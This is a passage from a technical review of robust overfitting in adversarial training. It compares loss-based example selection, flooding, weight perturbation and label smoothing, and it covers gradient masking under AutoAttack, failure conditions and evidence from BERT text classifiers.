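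Hameed and Buesser also combined temporal ensembling with weight perturbation, since temporal ensembling supposedly deals with large-loss examples and weight perturbation with small-loss ones. If these were separate causes of overfitting, one might expect the gains to add up. Final AutoAttack accuracy rose by 6.3 points with temporal ensembling, 7.3 with weight perturbation and 7.8 with both. This overlap is only weak evidence of a shared cause, because each method alone removed most of the late decline in accuracy and left little for the other to improve.

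Temporal ensembling failed on SVHN, where the final network reached 39.65% accuracy under AutoAttack, compared with 39.97% for plain training and 49.20% for weight perturbation. Hameed and Buesser attribute the failure to timing, because the network fits SVHN with high confidence very early and temporal ensembling starts only near the first learning-rate cut. A remedy that discourages close fitting therefore has to start before the network has fitted the images.

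### The result that does not fit

Yu and colleagues removed large-loss images at epoch 100, which should prevent the network from memorising them. In the invented example, this would remove both the medium and the hard image. Test robustness still fell about as much as usual. When Lee and colleagues removed hard images at the same stage of training, test robustness rose.

| Images removed | Share removed | When | Can an image return? | Late decline in test robustness |
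|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small current loss (Yu and colleagues) | Varies with the losses | From the first epoch | Yes, if its loss rises | Stopped |
| Large current loss (Yu and colleagues) | Varies with the losses | From epoch 100 | Apparently, if its loss falls | About as usual |
| Hardest by record (Dong and colleagues) | 30% | Before training | No | Stopped |
| Hardest by record (Lee and colleagues) | 20% | Near the learning-rate cut | No | Robust accuracy 1.56 points higher |

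Yu and colleagues' two removals differ in timing, but that does not explain their results. Yu, Shi and colleagues (2023) removed images with losses below 1.7 from epoch 100 onwards, and overfitting still fell sharply. They reported this in *Understanding Robust Overfitting from the Feature Generalization Perspective*, the revised version of the study that separated images from perturbations. The choice of loss range is not an obvious explanation either, because Yu and colleagues tried several ranges of large losses.

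A more promising explanation is that removed images can return to the training set. Yu and colleagues describe their removals as a special case of MLCAT, which sorts the images again in every batch. Test robustness peaks shortly after the learning-rate cut, so the cut also lowers losses on images outside the training set. The medium image's loss might drop from 1.7 to 1.4 without any training on it, and the image might then re-enter the training set and end with a loss of 0.4. The hard image, with a loss of 2.7, would probably stay out, because when Lee and colleagues trained a network without the 5,000 hardest images, it classified none of them correctly under attack.

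If this is right, large-loss removal keeps out the hardest images but readmits those of medium difficulty, which are enough to cause overfitting. That would be consistent with the results of Dong and colleagues, who had to remove about 30% of CIFAR-10 before the decline disappeared. It would also mean that "hard examples" describes the cause too narrowly.

When the rule instead removes small-loss images, an image returns to training once its loss rises enough. Lin and colleagues expected the losses of normally learned images to rise gradually after removal, and those of memorised images to stay low, keeping them out. Their measurements in ordinary training support this, since the loss of images that became small-loss late barely rose after removal. A rule based only on current loss may therefore exclude memorised images for longer than others.

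The number of images removed could also matter. In plain training, over 40% of images eventually have losses below 0.5, so a boundary of 1.5 can exclude much of each batch, which slows all further fitting. Dong and colleagues controlled for training set size by removing equal numbers of images at random. Yu and colleagues report no such control, so part of the benefit they found may come from training on fewer images, regardless of which ones are removed.

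It is also possible that the reconciliation is wrong and easy images contribute to the decline. Lee and colleagues found that robust accuracy is lower without the easiest images, which counts against this, but they measured the level of robustness, not how far it fell from its peak.

### Whether a loss floor is early stopping for each example

If close fitting is the problem, a network could stop training on each image once its loss is low enough. A similar idea in ordinary training is flooding, which Ishida, Yamane and colleagues (2020) proposed in *Do We Need Zero Training Loss After Achieving Zero Training Error?* Flooding replaces the average loss J(θ) of a batch with

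$$\tilde J(\theta)=|J(\theta)-b|+b,$$

where b is the flood level. While J is above b, training proceeds as usual. When J falls below b, the gradient changes sign and the update raises the loss, so the loss hovers around b. Ishida and colleagues reported better results with flooding than with early stopping, which they found sensitive to the randomness of a single run.

Flooding controls the average loss of a batch rather than the loss on each image. The six images used earlier to illustrate selection have losses from 0.2 to 3.6, with an average of 1.48. With b = 1.5, flooding would push up the loss on the whole batch, including the image at 3.6 that the network already gets wrong. If b were 1, it would push the batch's loss down, including on the image at 0.2. Applying the formula to each image separately with b = 1.5 would instead push up the loss on the four images below 1.5 and push it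 down on the other two.

Removing small-loss images is closer to early stopping for each example, because it stops training on an image once its loss reaches the boundary. That loss can still fall as the network learns from other images. MLCAT's loss scaling does not create a floor, because the enlarged gradient keeps its direction and each update still pushes the network to fit the image.

Some researchers have applied early stopping to single examples in ordinary training, to save computation. Yuan, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Instance-dependent Early Stopping*, stop updating on an example when the second-order difference of its loss,

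$$L_i^{(t)}-2L_i^{(t-1)}+L_i^{(t-2)},$$

stays close to zero over several epochs. This cut the number of examples used for updates by 10% to 50% without reducing test accuracy. However, the rule detects a steady loss, which need not be a small one. As *Theory-Guided Instance-Dependent Early Stopping via Second-Order Loss Dynamics* (2026) points out, the label "mastered" for such an example refers only to the stability of its loss. In adversarial training, a hard image stuck at 2.7 before the learning-rate cut could qualify as easily as an easy one at 0.1.

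A common floor also stops training on easy images sooner than on hard ones. In the invented example, a floor of 1.5 stops training on the easy image before epoch 10 and on the hard one only after epoch 110, although the network can safely learn more from the easy one. *AdaFlood* (2023) sets each example's flood level according to its difficulty, which it estimates using auxiliary networks trained on parts of the data that exclude that example. An adversarial version could let the network fit an image closely when other images help it do so, and stop earlier when only memorisation would lower the loss further.

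A network could memorise its training examples even with a high floor on the loss. Ishida and colleagues note that a network trained with flooding can still classify every training example correctly. At a loss of 1.5, the network assigns an image's correct class a probability of only 22%, but it still classifies the image correctly if the other nine classes share the remaining 78% evenly, at under 9% each.

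### An experiment that would decide it

The competing explanations disagree most about easy images with small losses and hard images with large ones. An experiment could separate them as follows:

1. Rank the training images by their record in several earlier runs, and divide them into an easier and a harder half.
2. Train one network on all the images until shortly after the learning-rate cut, then measure every image's current adversarial loss.
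3. Continue training in separate runs, each of which permanently removes the same number of images from one of the four groups below. Two control runs remove random images or none.
4. Compare how far accuracy under AutoAttack falls by the end.

| Images removed | If hard examples cause the decline | If small-loss examples cause it | If memorised hard examples cause it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy, small loss | Little change | Smaller decline | Little change |
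| Easy, large loss | Little change | Little change | Little change |
| Hard, small loss | Smaller decline | Smaller decline | Smaller decline |
| Hard, large loss | Smaller decline | Little change | Smaller decline, if the network would have memorised them later |

The small-loss images cannot be split into hard and easy groups before the learning-rate cut, because few hard images have small losses by then. More should have them by epoch 110 or 120, but splitting that late would miss the first part of the decline. Hard small-loss images will tend to have losses just below the small-loss threshold and easy ones far below it, so the experiment should compare images with similar losses. It should also balance the classes, since the hardest CIFAR-10 images are mostly animals.

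Each run with groups of 5,000 images would need to be repeated several times because the effect may be small. In Lee and colleagues' main comparison, removing the hardest 5,000 images raised robust accuracy by only 0.76 points, little more than the variation of up to 0.6 points between Yu and colleagues' runs.

A second version of the experiment should let hard large-loss images return to training once their losses fall below the boundary. If removing these images permanently reduced the decline but removing them temporarily did not, the harm would come from fitting them late, and their return would explain why Yu and colleagues still saw overfitting. If neither kind of removal reduced the decline, but removing easy small-loss images did, the reconciliation would be wrong.

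## Whether the gain survives strong attacks and early stopping

Selecting examples by loss is worthwhile only if it produces a more robust network than plain adversarial training with early stopping. Under strong attacks, the reported gains over that baseline are mostly between zero and two points. Some reweighting methods appear to gain much more under PGD only because they make PGD a weaker attack.

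### Adding the hard images back

Liu and colleagues started with the 10,000 easiest CIFAR-10 images and added harder ones step by step. Peak test robustness rose, but the networks kept the gain only with early stopping. They found the same pattern on SVHN, starting with the 20,000 easiest images.

The network trained only on the easiest images therefore had the flattest curve but was not the most robust. With early stopping, removing hard images seems to reduce robustness.

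Two features of the experiment weaken that conclusion. First, each step makes the training set larger as well as harder, and there is no comparison with adding 10,000 typical images. Dong and colleagues found that removing random images reduces robustness much more than removing the same number of hard ones, so hard images may help, but less than other images do. Second, Liu and colleagues measured robustness with ten-step PGD, which overstates the robustness of networks trained on hard images.

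### Why PGD favours networks trained on hard images

On the full CIFAR-10 training set, Dong and colleagues' ResNet-18 reached 52.07% accuracy under ten-step PGD and 48.12% under AutoAttack, a difference of about four points. The difference shrank considerably when they removed hard images before training, but stayed about the same when they removed random ones. They compared best checkpoints, so robust overfitting doesn't explain this pattern.

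They then repeated one comparison five times, training with and without the hardest 20% of images. Under PGD, the network trained on all the images was about two points more robust, even when the attack ran for 1,000 steps. Under two attacks that use no gradients, the difference was smaller than the variation between runs. Under AutoAttack, and under attacks generated using a separate network, the network trained without the hardest images may have been slightly more robust.

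A researcher who used only PGD would conclude that removing a fifth of the images lowers robustness by two points, when it has almost no effect. PGD-only results can understate the benefit of removing hard images, and the gains in the nested experiment may partly reflect the same error. Running AutoAttack on those nested networks would show whether they do.

Dong and colleagues suspect that the error arises because hard images lie close to the decision boundary. If two such images come from different classes, the sets of perturbed images an attacker can reach from them may overlap or nearly touch. A network that fits both has to change its output sharply over a short distance. PGD follows the local slope of the loss, which is then a poor guide to where the loss is highest. Taking more steps therefore helps little. Going from 10 to 1,000 steps lowered the accuracy of the network trained on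 all the images by only one point.

### How reweighting can mislead an attack

A method that emphasises hard images should make this error worse. Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2020) proposed such a method, GAIRAT, in *Geometry-aware Instance-reweighted Adversarial Training*. Like Yu and colleagues, they blame the growing number of images that withstand the attack, which they say outweigh the few on which it still succeeds. They argue that even large networks have too little capacity to fit every attacked image, so training should concentrate on images near the decision boundary.

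GAIRAT estimates an image's distance from the boundary by κ, the number of PGD steps for which the network still classifies it correctly. With K steps in total, the weight is

$$w=\tfrac12\Big[1+\tanh\big(\lambda+5(1-2\kappa/K)\big)\Big],$$

where λ shifts the point at which the weight falls. With λ = 0 and ten steps, an image that the network misclassifies before any attack has a weight of almost 1. At κ = 5 the weight is 0.5, and an image that survives the whole attack has a weight of about 0.00005. GAIRAT therefore comes close to removing the images that withstand the attack. The weights take effect only after an initial period of plain adversarial training.

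On a Wide ResNet, GAIRAT raised the best PGD-20 accuracy from 51.96% to 57.81% and the final accuracy from 46.73% to 53.76%. It also did better under PGD+, a stronger version with 40 steps and five random starts. But the robustness of the authors' ResNet-18s fell to around 40% under an older attack by Carlini and Wagner, which uses a different loss. The authors attributed this to a mismatch between the attacks used in training and in testing.

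*Evaluating the Robustness of Geometry-Aware Instance-Reweighted Adversarial Training* (Hitaj et al., 2021) exposed the problem with a small change to PGD. The modified attack multiplies the network's class scores, or logits, by a constant before computing the loss it tries to raise. This "logit scaling" is used only in the attack and doesn't change the network's decisions.

| Network | PGD-20 | PGD-20, scores × 10 | PGD+ | PGD+, scores × 10 |
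|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain adversarial training | 46.73% | 52.61% | 46.08% | 49.96% |
| GAIRAT | 53.76% | 43.89% | 50.32% | 43.27% |

Zhang, Zhu and colleagues reported the unscaled figures for their final networks. Hitaj and colleagues obtained the scaled figures from a GAIRAT network they had retrained and a publicly available plain network, so differences between columns may partly reflect different networks. An attacker would choose whichever attack works best. By that measure, the plain network is at 46.08% and GAIRAT at 43.27%, so GAIRAT goes from leading by seven points under PGD-20 to trailing by nearly three.

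An invented example shows how scaling the scores can help an attack. Suppose a network gives the correct class a score of 1, one rival class 0.8 and the other eight classes 0. The cross-entropy gradient weights each wrong class in proportion to its probability. The rival is by far the easiest class to reach, but it gets only 22% of this weight, and the other eight classes share the remaining 78%. Multiplying the scores by ten gives 10, 8 and 0, and raises the rival's share to 99.7%.

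Hitaj and colleagues attribute the effect to stronger gradients. But PGD uses only the sign of the gradient, so the gradient's direction probably matters more than its size. In a network whose scores are already large, the same multiplication instead pushes the probability of the correct class so close to 1 that the gradient nearly vanishes, which would explain why the attack on the plain network became weaker.

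Hitaj and colleagues did not run AutoAttack on GAIRAT, but Dong and colleagues did, using a ResNet-18:

| Attack | Plain adversarial training | GAIRAT |
|---|---|---|
| PGD, 10 steps | 52.07% | 59.51% |
| PGD, 1,000 steps | 51.04% | 59.33% |
| Square Attack (uses scores, no gradients) | 56.19% | 41.98% |
| RayS (uses only the predicted class) | 56.86% | 44.17% |
| AutoAttack | 48.12% | 32.34% |

Attacks without access to gradients should be weaker than PGD, and they are weaker against the plain network. They are much stronger than PGD against GAIRAT, which is a clear sign of gradient masking. Running PGD for longer reveals almost none of this weakness. MART, which puts extra weight on images the network is unsure about, showed a milder form of the problem. It beat TRADES by 1.25 points under ten-step PGD but lost by 2.01 under AutoAttack.

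Liu and colleagues cite GAIRAT's failure as support for their view that training should not concentrate on hard images. The failure gives equal reason for caution about removing small-loss images. Lin and colleagues removed such images, and their networks, like GAIRAT's, had higher accuracy under PGD but lower accuracy under AutoAttack.

### Whether favouring small losses carries the same risk

Favouring small-loss examples can also make PGD overestimate robustness, as happened with the loss-scaling version of MLCAT. The risk seems to depend on how an example's weight changes as its loss approaches zero. In plain training, the gradient on the correct class's score has size 1 − p, where p is the probability of that class. At a loss of 0.1 this is about 0.095, so training does little to raise the score further. Loss scaling with a minimum of 1.5 multiplies that gradient by 15, to 1.43, and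 the result approaches 1.5 as the loss goes to zero, so training keeps pushing the score up. That would produce very large scores and leave PGD with vanishing gradients, the reverse of what seems to happen in GAIRAT.

The usual selection rules don't have this property. A threshold or a fixed fraction leaves the gradient of a selected example at 1 − p, and the smooth rule with c = 1 makes it p(1 − p), or 0.086 at a loss of 0.1. Rescaling the weights across a batch raises these gradients somewhat, but they still fall to zero as p approaches 1. This suggests that ordinary small-loss selection is safer than loss scaling, though it doesn't prove that the resulting networks are free of gradient masking.

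Removing hard images narrowed the difference between accuracy under PGD and AutoAttack, and the smooth rule improved AutoAttack accuracy in both of Liu and colleagues' tests. For fast adversarial training, they measured the 1.67-point gain by comparing final networks, because they used no validation set to choose a checkpoint. Their curves show that weighting reduced late overfitting, so early stopping might have given the baseline part of the same gain.

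Their fine-tuning test is fairer to the baseline. They limited training to five epochs because plain adversarial training began to deteriorate after that, so the baseline was effectively stopped near its peak. Weighting still added 0.92 points on CIFAR-10, which is probably closer to what the smooth rule adds on top of early stopping.

### Selection against other remedies

Many other methods address robust overfitting, and the fairest available way to compare them with selection is by how much each improves on its own early-stopped baseline. The strongest general-purpose method that changes only the training procedure may be adversarial weight perturbation (AWP), which Wu, Xia and Wang (2020) introduced in *Adversarial Weight Perturbation Helps Robust Generalization*. The table lists best-checkpoint accuracies on CIFAR-10 under AutoAttack.

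| Remedy | Base method | Network | Baseline | With remedy | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hardest 20% removed | Plain | ResNet-18 | 48.12% | 48.24% | 0.12 |
| Hardest 20% removed | TRADES | ResNet-18 | 48.18% | 49.35% | 1.17 |
| Co-teaching | Plain | ResNet-18 | 47.74% | 49.60% | 1.86 |
| AWP | Plain | ResNet-18 | 47.99% | 49.94% | 1.95 |
| AWP | Plain | Wide ResNet | 52.60% | 54.04% | 1.44 |
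| AWP | TRADES | Wide ResNet | 53.08% | 56.17% | 3.09 |
| Extra unlabelled images | TRADES | Wide ResNet | 53.08% | 59.53% | 6.45 |

The removal figures come from Dong and colleagues, the co-teaching row from *Exploring Memorization in Adversarial Training*, the ResNet-18 row for AWP from Yu and colleagues, and the rest from Wu, Xia and Wang. Each gain compares networks within one study, but the network trained with extra images was shallower than its baseline, so its gain, if anything, understates the value of the data.

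Small differences in the table mean little, because Dong and colleagues report the highest accuracy reached on the test set, as do Wu, Xia and Wang, and this slightly overstates every method's accuracy. When Rice and colleagues chose a checkpoint on held-out data instead, their accuracy was 0.2 points lower, a larger difference than the gain from removing hard images under plain adversarial training.

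Co-teaching nearly matches AWP on a ResNet-18, but it trains two networks, while AWP adds only about 8% to the training time. AWP also helps on large networks, where removing hard images is less dependable. Dong and colleagues found that removing the hardest 20% helped less as they made a Wide ResNet deeper, and that it lowered robustness at the depth commonly used in benchmarks. Lee and colleagues did see a gain in a Wide ResNet, but they removed the images only partway through training.

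Wu, Xia and Wang tried two common forms of data augmentation: mixup, which blends pairs of images and their labels, and cutout, which blanks out part of an image. Neither these nor penalties on large weights gave a higher peak than plain adversarial training with early stopping. AWP raised the peak from 52.79% to 55.39% under PGD-20. Averaging a network's parameters over training also looks competitive with selection. It added 1.93 points under A³, though on top of another remedy, Lee and colleagues' label smoothing.

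Their experiments also show why the gap between training and test robustness is a poor guide to test robustness. Early stopping had the smallest gap of the methods they compared but not the highest test robustness, because it left training robustness at only about 60%. Making AWP's perturbation too large shrank the gap further but lowered robustness on both training and test data.

Extra data gives the largest gain in the table. The extra images in that row are photographs that another network labelled automatically. Such images can also make a weak method look strong. A GAIRAT network trained with them reached 59% under AutoAttack, as Hitaj and colleagues note, but the network in the last row did as well without GAIRAT's weights. Extra data also added far more than selection did in Liu and colleagues' fine-tuning test.

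Researchers can also enlarge the training set with diffusion models, which create new images from random noise. The survey *Adversarial Training* (Zhao, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) describes work that did this and found that better diffusion models improved the results further. In principle, dropping a fifth of the images during selection should matter less when replacements are easy to produce. Selection could also become unnecessary if the network learns from the new images the features that it would otherwise have to memorise.

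### Recent methods and missing comparisons

Selection by loss has a minor place in recent work. In their survey, Zhao and colleagues group the field by data, network design and training configuration. The filtering they mention discards data on which the attack has little effect, which is nearly the opposite of small-loss selection. In *S2O*, Jin, Yi and colleagues (2026) add a penalty that reduces correlations among a network's weights, and report that it improves other adversarial training methods as well as plain training. The earlier training methods they review include softer labels, generated images and weight perturbation, but not selection by loss.

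Other methods from 2025 and 2026 also keep the hard images. Lee and colleagues soften those images' labels, while Li and Spratling combine AWP with a stronger penalty on vulnerable images. These are examples, not a ranking, and the top entries on the RobustBench leaderboard may work differently.

The most useful missing experiment would be to train the same network with selection, with AWP and with both, then use AutoAttack to test the checkpoints chosen on validation data. Dong and colleagues and Liu and colleagues tested selection without AWP, so their results don't show whether selection adds anything to a network that already resists overfitting. Hameed and Buesser found an overlap between temporal ensembling and weight perturbation, which suggests that the gain from combining selection with AWP could be small.

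A second comparison would repeat the removal experiments on a large network trained with generated images, varying the amount of extra data but keeping the number of training updates fixed. A third would test small-loss weighting with a gradient-free attack and with logit scaling over a range of constants. AutoAttack already guards against most gradient masking, but these tests would show whether small-loss weighting changes the scale of the logits and whether its published PGD results should be revised up or down.

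## Conditions under which selection fails

Small-loss selection improves only slightly on an early-stopped network, so dropping too many examples, or dropping them at the wrong time, can easily cancel the gain. Researchers have measured worse results from removing too many images and from selecting under weak attacks, and one weighting scheme failed completely. Selection could plausibly also harm rare subgroups, but apparently no one has measured this in adversarial training.

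### Removing too many images

Late in training, Lee and colleagues removed between 0 and 35% of CIFAR-10 images, starting with either the hardest or the easiest. Removing easy images lowered robust accuracy, while removing hard images raised it for shares up to about 20% and lowered it for larger shares.

Well before robust accuracy peaks, removing more examples starts to lower clean accuracy by more than it raises robust accuracy. Removing the first tenth raised robust accuracy by 0.76 points and lowered clean accuracy by 0.75, while removing the second tenth raised robust accuracy by 0.80 points and lowered clean accuracy by 1.74.

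Lee and colleagues extend their memorisation model to describe images of intermediate difficulty. In the extended model, the robust feature of image i has average strength a_i μ, where a_i lies between 0 and 1. If a_i μ is no larger than the budget ε, an attack can cancel the feature on average, and the image counts as hard. Removing images whose a_i μ is larger than ε discards features that would have helped under attack.

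Nobody can observe a_i directly, so the right share must be found by trial and error. Softening labels in proportion to difficulty makes the results less sensitive to this choice. Lee and colleagues tried five smoothing strengths on CIFAR-10, and all five gave higher robust accuracy (52.37% to 54.29%) than training without smoothing.

### Weak attacks

The same model explains why the best share depends on the budget. Suppose the a_i are spread evenly between 0 and 1 and μ is 40/255. An attack with a budget of 8/255 then cancels the robust feature of 20% of the images, compared with 10% at 4/255 and 5% at 2/255. Removing the hardest tenth at 2/255 would therefore discard as many useful images as useless ones.

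Lee and colleagues removed the hardest tenth of CIFAR-10 at each of these budgets. The table gives the resulting change in robust accuracy under A³, in points.

| Budget | Plain adversarial training | TRADES |
|---|---|---|
| 8/255 | +0.76 | +0.56 |
| 4/255 | +0.68 | −0.18 |
| 2/255 | −0.34 | −0.60 |

These changes are small enough that variation between runs could explain much of each one, but both methods show the same trend. There is also little robust overfitting to prevent at 2/255.

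The effect of selection also depends on the share of hard examples in the training set. Lee and colleagues trained networks on 5,000 hard and 5,000 random images, then dropped the hard half at epoch 100. Test accuracy rose even in ordinary training without attacks, though it rose more in adversarial training. When half of the data is hard, removing hard examples can evidently help at perturbation budgets where it would be useless on the full dataset.

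### Moving a threshold to another dataset

A loss threshold does not transfer between datasets with different numbers of classes. Yu and colleagues used a threshold of 1.5 on CIFAR-10, so to select an example, the model must give the correct class about twice the probability of an even guess. On CIFAR-100 the same threshold would require 22 times the probability of an even guess, so they used 4.0.

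Removing a fixed share avoids this problem, but it assumes that every dataset contains the same proportion of harmful images. Lee and colleagues removed the hardest tenth of four datasets at a budget of 8/255, with these changes in robust accuracy:

| Dataset | Plain adversarial training | TRADES |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | +0.76 | +0.56 |
| CIFAR-100 | +0.69 | +0.96 |
| SVHN | +5.67 | +0.33 |
| STL-10 | +0.03 | +1.75 |

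The large gain on SVHN is probably due more to a weak baseline than to removal. That baseline reached only 35.20% under A³, whereas the smaller network of Yu and colleagues reached 45.09% under AutoAttack. TRADES gained more on STL-10 than on any other dataset, although STL-10 has just 5,000 labelled training images and removal might be expected to hurt when data is scarce. The best share to remove seems to depend on the training method as well as the data.

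Tuning the share of examples to remove for each combination of dataset, method and budget takes more held-out data than researchers usually set aside. With 1,000 held-out images and an accuracy near 50%, the standard error is about 1.6 points, twice the gain from removing a tenth of CIFAR-10. Comparing two networks on the same images is somewhat more precise, but tuning on 1,000 images will still often lead to the wrong share.

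### Selecting too early

An untrained network gives nearly the same output for every image, so an image's loss depends mostly on its label. Suppose it gives every image a 14% probability of being a frog and 8% each of being a cat or a dog, the lowest of any class. Every frog then has a loss of 1.97 and every cat or dog a loss of 2.53. A rule that keeps the 80% of images with the smallest losses would drop all the cats and dogs. The network would learn never to predict those classes, their losses would rise, and the rule would go on excluding them.

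Smooth weights cause a milder version of this. In plain training, the classes that the network underrates produce the largest gradients, which soon even out its initial preferences. Suppose instead that each image is weighted by the probability the network gives its correct class, in a batch with equal numbers from every class. If the network initially gives every image a 14% chance of being a frog and an 8% chance of being a cat, frogs get 14% of the total weight and cats 8%. The average gradient on each class's score is then zero, so training doesn't correct the preferences until the network starts to tell images apart.

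This might explain why Liu and colleagues' version of this weighting, which had improved fast adversarial training and fine-tuning, failed in standard adversarial training. When Lee and colleagues used Liu and colleagues' code in that setting, robust accuracy under A³ was 21.93%, compared with 51.81% without the weights. Clean accuracy was 25.91%, roughly what a network would score if it recognised only two or three of the ten classes. Lee and colleagues do not give a cause or break the result down by class, so the explanation is a guess. It fits the success in fine-tuning, where the network already recognises every class, but not the success in fast adversarial training.

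Lee and colleagues got a much better result by giving hard images less weight, based on the model's errors on them earlier in training. Robust accuracy rose from 51.80% to 53.20%. Their scheme differs from the failed one in both its score and its timing, so it is unclear which difference explains the better result.

Most methods have a warm-up period before selection begins, but its length varies widely. For the first two epochs, Ye and colleagues randomly choose which images to attack, because early estimates of the margin are unreliable. Co-teaching phases in its selection over ten epochs. Lee and colleagues wait until epoch 90, as do Liu and colleagues when they run self-adaptive training. *Step-E* (2025) describes a method that drops large-loss examples in ordinary training, and lists the method's hand-picked warm-up length as a limitation.

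The closest thing to a test of warm-up length in adversarial training concerns label smoothing, not removal. Lee and colleagues varied how many epochs they used to score the images and when they began to smooth the labels:

| Epochs used for scoring | Smoothing begins | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy (A³) |
|---|---|---|---|
| First 10 | Epoch 10 | 84.13% | 53.34% |
| First 50 | Epoch 50 | 86.33% | 54.05% |
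| First 90 | Epoch 90 | 87.13% | 54.03% |
| First 100 | Epoch 100 | 86.94% | 53.80% |
| First 90 of an earlier run | Start of training | 86.62% | 53.69% |

The last row helps separate the effect of score quality from that of timing. Smoothing from the start did little harm when the scores came from 90 epochs of an earlier run. With scores from only ten epochs, clean accuracy was 2.5 points lower and robust accuracy 0.35 points lower. Early scores therefore seem good enough to find many of the harmful images, but they also pick out images needed for clean accuracy. Waiting until the learning rate had dropped also lowered robustness slightly, presumably because memorisation had already begun.

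Selection mistakes should do more harm when removal is permanent. The network no longer trains on a removed image, so the image's loss may stay high whether or not the removal was justified. Rules that score every image again in each batch can correct only some of these mistakes.

### Unequal classes and rare subgroups

Classes differ greatly in robustness even without selection. Lee and colleagues split CIFAR-10 into five easier classes (aeroplanes, cars, horses, ships and trucks) and five harder ones (birds, cats, deer, dogs and frogs). Their plain network reached 67.62% accuracy under A³ on the easier classes and 35.98% on the harder ones. Most of the hardest images come from the harder classes, so removing them leaves fewer examples of those classes to train on and pushes the network to predict those classes less often.

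Lee and colleagues lost most of the small gain from removal under TRADES when they tried the obvious remedy of removing the same number of images from each class, much as Liu and colleagues balanced their subsets. When they ranked the images by any of three other difficulty scores, balancing eliminated the entire gain. They argue that when classes differ in difficulty, balanced subsets no longer contain the hardest images.

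Average accuracy can rise while accuracy on some classes falls. The 1.56-point gain from removing the hardest fifth of the images could come from a similar rise in every class, or from a rise of 5 points in the easier classes and a fall of about 2 in the harder ones. Lee and colleagues report accuracy for the two groups only with label smoothing, which raised it by 1.04 points on the easier classes and 3.46 on the harder ones. Measuring the same effect for removal would only require breaking down the test results by class.

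Subgroups within a class are harder to protect, because the labels do not identify them. Suppose 5% of the ship images show ships from directly above. The network trains on few of them, so their losses are large and selection may remove them all. In a test set with ten equal classes, they make up 0.5% of the images, so a 40-point drop in robust accuracy on them would lower overall robust accuracy by only 0.2 points, and a slight gain elsewhere would hide it. *Step-E* lists the loss of minority or rare patterns among the dangers of dropping examples indiscriminately, but does not measure it. Testing for it would require a dataset with labelled subgroups.

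### Mislabelled images

Small-loss selection can fail on a badly labelled dataset, even though it was developed to deal with wrong labels, because correctly labelled images can also have large losses under attack. In a linear classifier with the logistic loss, an unusual but correctly labelled image with a margin of 1 has a loss of 0.31, and a mislabelled one with a margin of −3 has a loss of 3.05. An attack that reduces every margin by 2 raises these losses to 1.31 and 5.01. A loss threshold of 1 therefore separates the two images before the attack but excludes both afterwards.

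The two losses are still in the same order, so a rule based on rank could still tell the images apart if the number of wrong labels were known. In a deep network, an attack affects some images much more than others and may also change the order. A correct label may also become partly wrong once the attack has altered the image, a mismatch that *Label Noise in Adversarial Training* describes.

The best direct evidence suggests that adversarial training keeps mislabelled and correctly labelled images distinguishable for longer than ordinary training does. In *Understanding the Interaction of Adversarial Training with Noisy Labels*, Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2021) randomly changed 20% or 40% of CIFAR-10 labels and tracked the network's accuracy on unattacked training images. In ordinary training, accuracy on the mislabelled images caught up with accuracy on the others by epoch 100. In adversarial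 training, a large gap remained. They suggest that this happens because a mislabelled image usually sits among correctly labelled ones. Training on attacked copies of those neighbours makes the network's output smooth across the whole area, which prevents the network from fitting the wrong label in a small region around the mislabelled image.

This finding concerns accuracy on clean images, so it does not rule out overlap in adversarial loss. Zhu and colleagues recommend instead scoring images by the number of PGD steps needed to change the prediction, which they say can separate wrong labels from right ones better than the loss does. If one step is enough, the label is probably wrong. But they also report that the same score picks out rare images, so a rule that drops images with low step counts could remove the rare images that are most important to keep along with the label errors.

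The separation probably does not last in every network, since a Wide ResNet trained with TRADES can memorise completely random labels. In *Nrat*, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2024) also added random label errors to CIFAR-10 and found that clean and robust accuracy both fell as the share of errors grew. With 20% or 40% of labels wrong, clean test accuracy also began to decline partway through training, which they call "double overfitting". Zhu and colleagues saw no obvious decline of this kind. Different training schedules might explain the discrepancy, but neither group tested this.

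As a remedy, Chen and colleagues change the loss function and keep all the images. They use losses whose values add up to a constant C over all K possible labels. If a share η of the labels switches evenly to the other classes, the expected loss on an image with true label y is

$$(1-\eta)L(y)+\frac{\eta}{K-1}\sum_{j\ne y}L(j)=\Big(1-\frac{\eta K}{K-1}\Big)L(y)+\frac{\eta C}{K-1}.$$

Some losses have the same sum over all labels, whatever the model predicts. With ten classes and 40% of labels wrong, with the errors spread evenly over the other classes, the expected value of such a loss on the noisy label is 0.56 times the loss on the true label plus a constant. The noise therefore shrinks the differences in expected loss between classifiers but doesn't change which classifier is best. Cross-entropy lacks this property because its sum over the labels varies with the prediction.

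Chen and colleagues argue that the result also holds for attacked images, which is doubtful for plain adversarial training. PGD uses the label to choose the perturbation, so each possible label produces a different attacked image, and the losses need not add up to a constant. Their method largely avoids this problem by building on TRADES, which applies the label only to the clean image. They report that it matches or beats existing methods on noisy data, but concede that the guarantee is weaker when label errors follow a pattern, such as trucks labelled as cars.

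Selection can also fail when label errors follow a pattern. If most pickup trucks in a dataset are labeled "car", a network can learn the mistake as easily as any other regularity. Those images will then have small losses, so a small-loss rule will keep them. *Step-E* acknowledges this weakness and suggests adding other signals, such as the network's uncertainty.

### Evidence from text

Selection by adversarial loss has also had mixed results in language models. In *Characterizing the Impacts of Instances on Robustness*, Zheng, Xi and colleagues (2023) fine-tuned BERT, a 2018 language model, on sentiment classification (SST-2) and duplicate-question detection (QQP). They scored each training example by its average adversarial loss, using PGD on the vectors that represent the words. They fine-tuned without attacks, except in a comparison with FreeLB, a form of adversarial training for text.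 They measured robustness with TextFooler, an attack that replaces words with synonyms.

| Training data | SST-2: clean | SST-2: robust | QQP: clean | QQP: robust |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All examples | 92.1% | 6.1% | 90.1% | 20.8% |
| Easiest half | 91.1% | 23.9% | 75.5% | 28.7% |
| Hardest half | 93.1% | 4.7% | 86.2% | 18.3% |
| All examples, FreeLB | 91.7% | 29.4% | 90.2% | 27.4% |

On SST-2, training on the easiest half of the examples greatly improved robustness with little drop in clean accuracy. On QQP, keeping the easiest half lowered clean accuracy by 14.6 points, so the right share to keep depends on the dataset for text as well. Keeping too few examples also failed, and training on only the easiest tenth of SST-2 gave a robust accuracy of 9.9%. Examples had to be ranked by their loss under attack, since training on the half with the smallest ordinary losses gave 12.7%.

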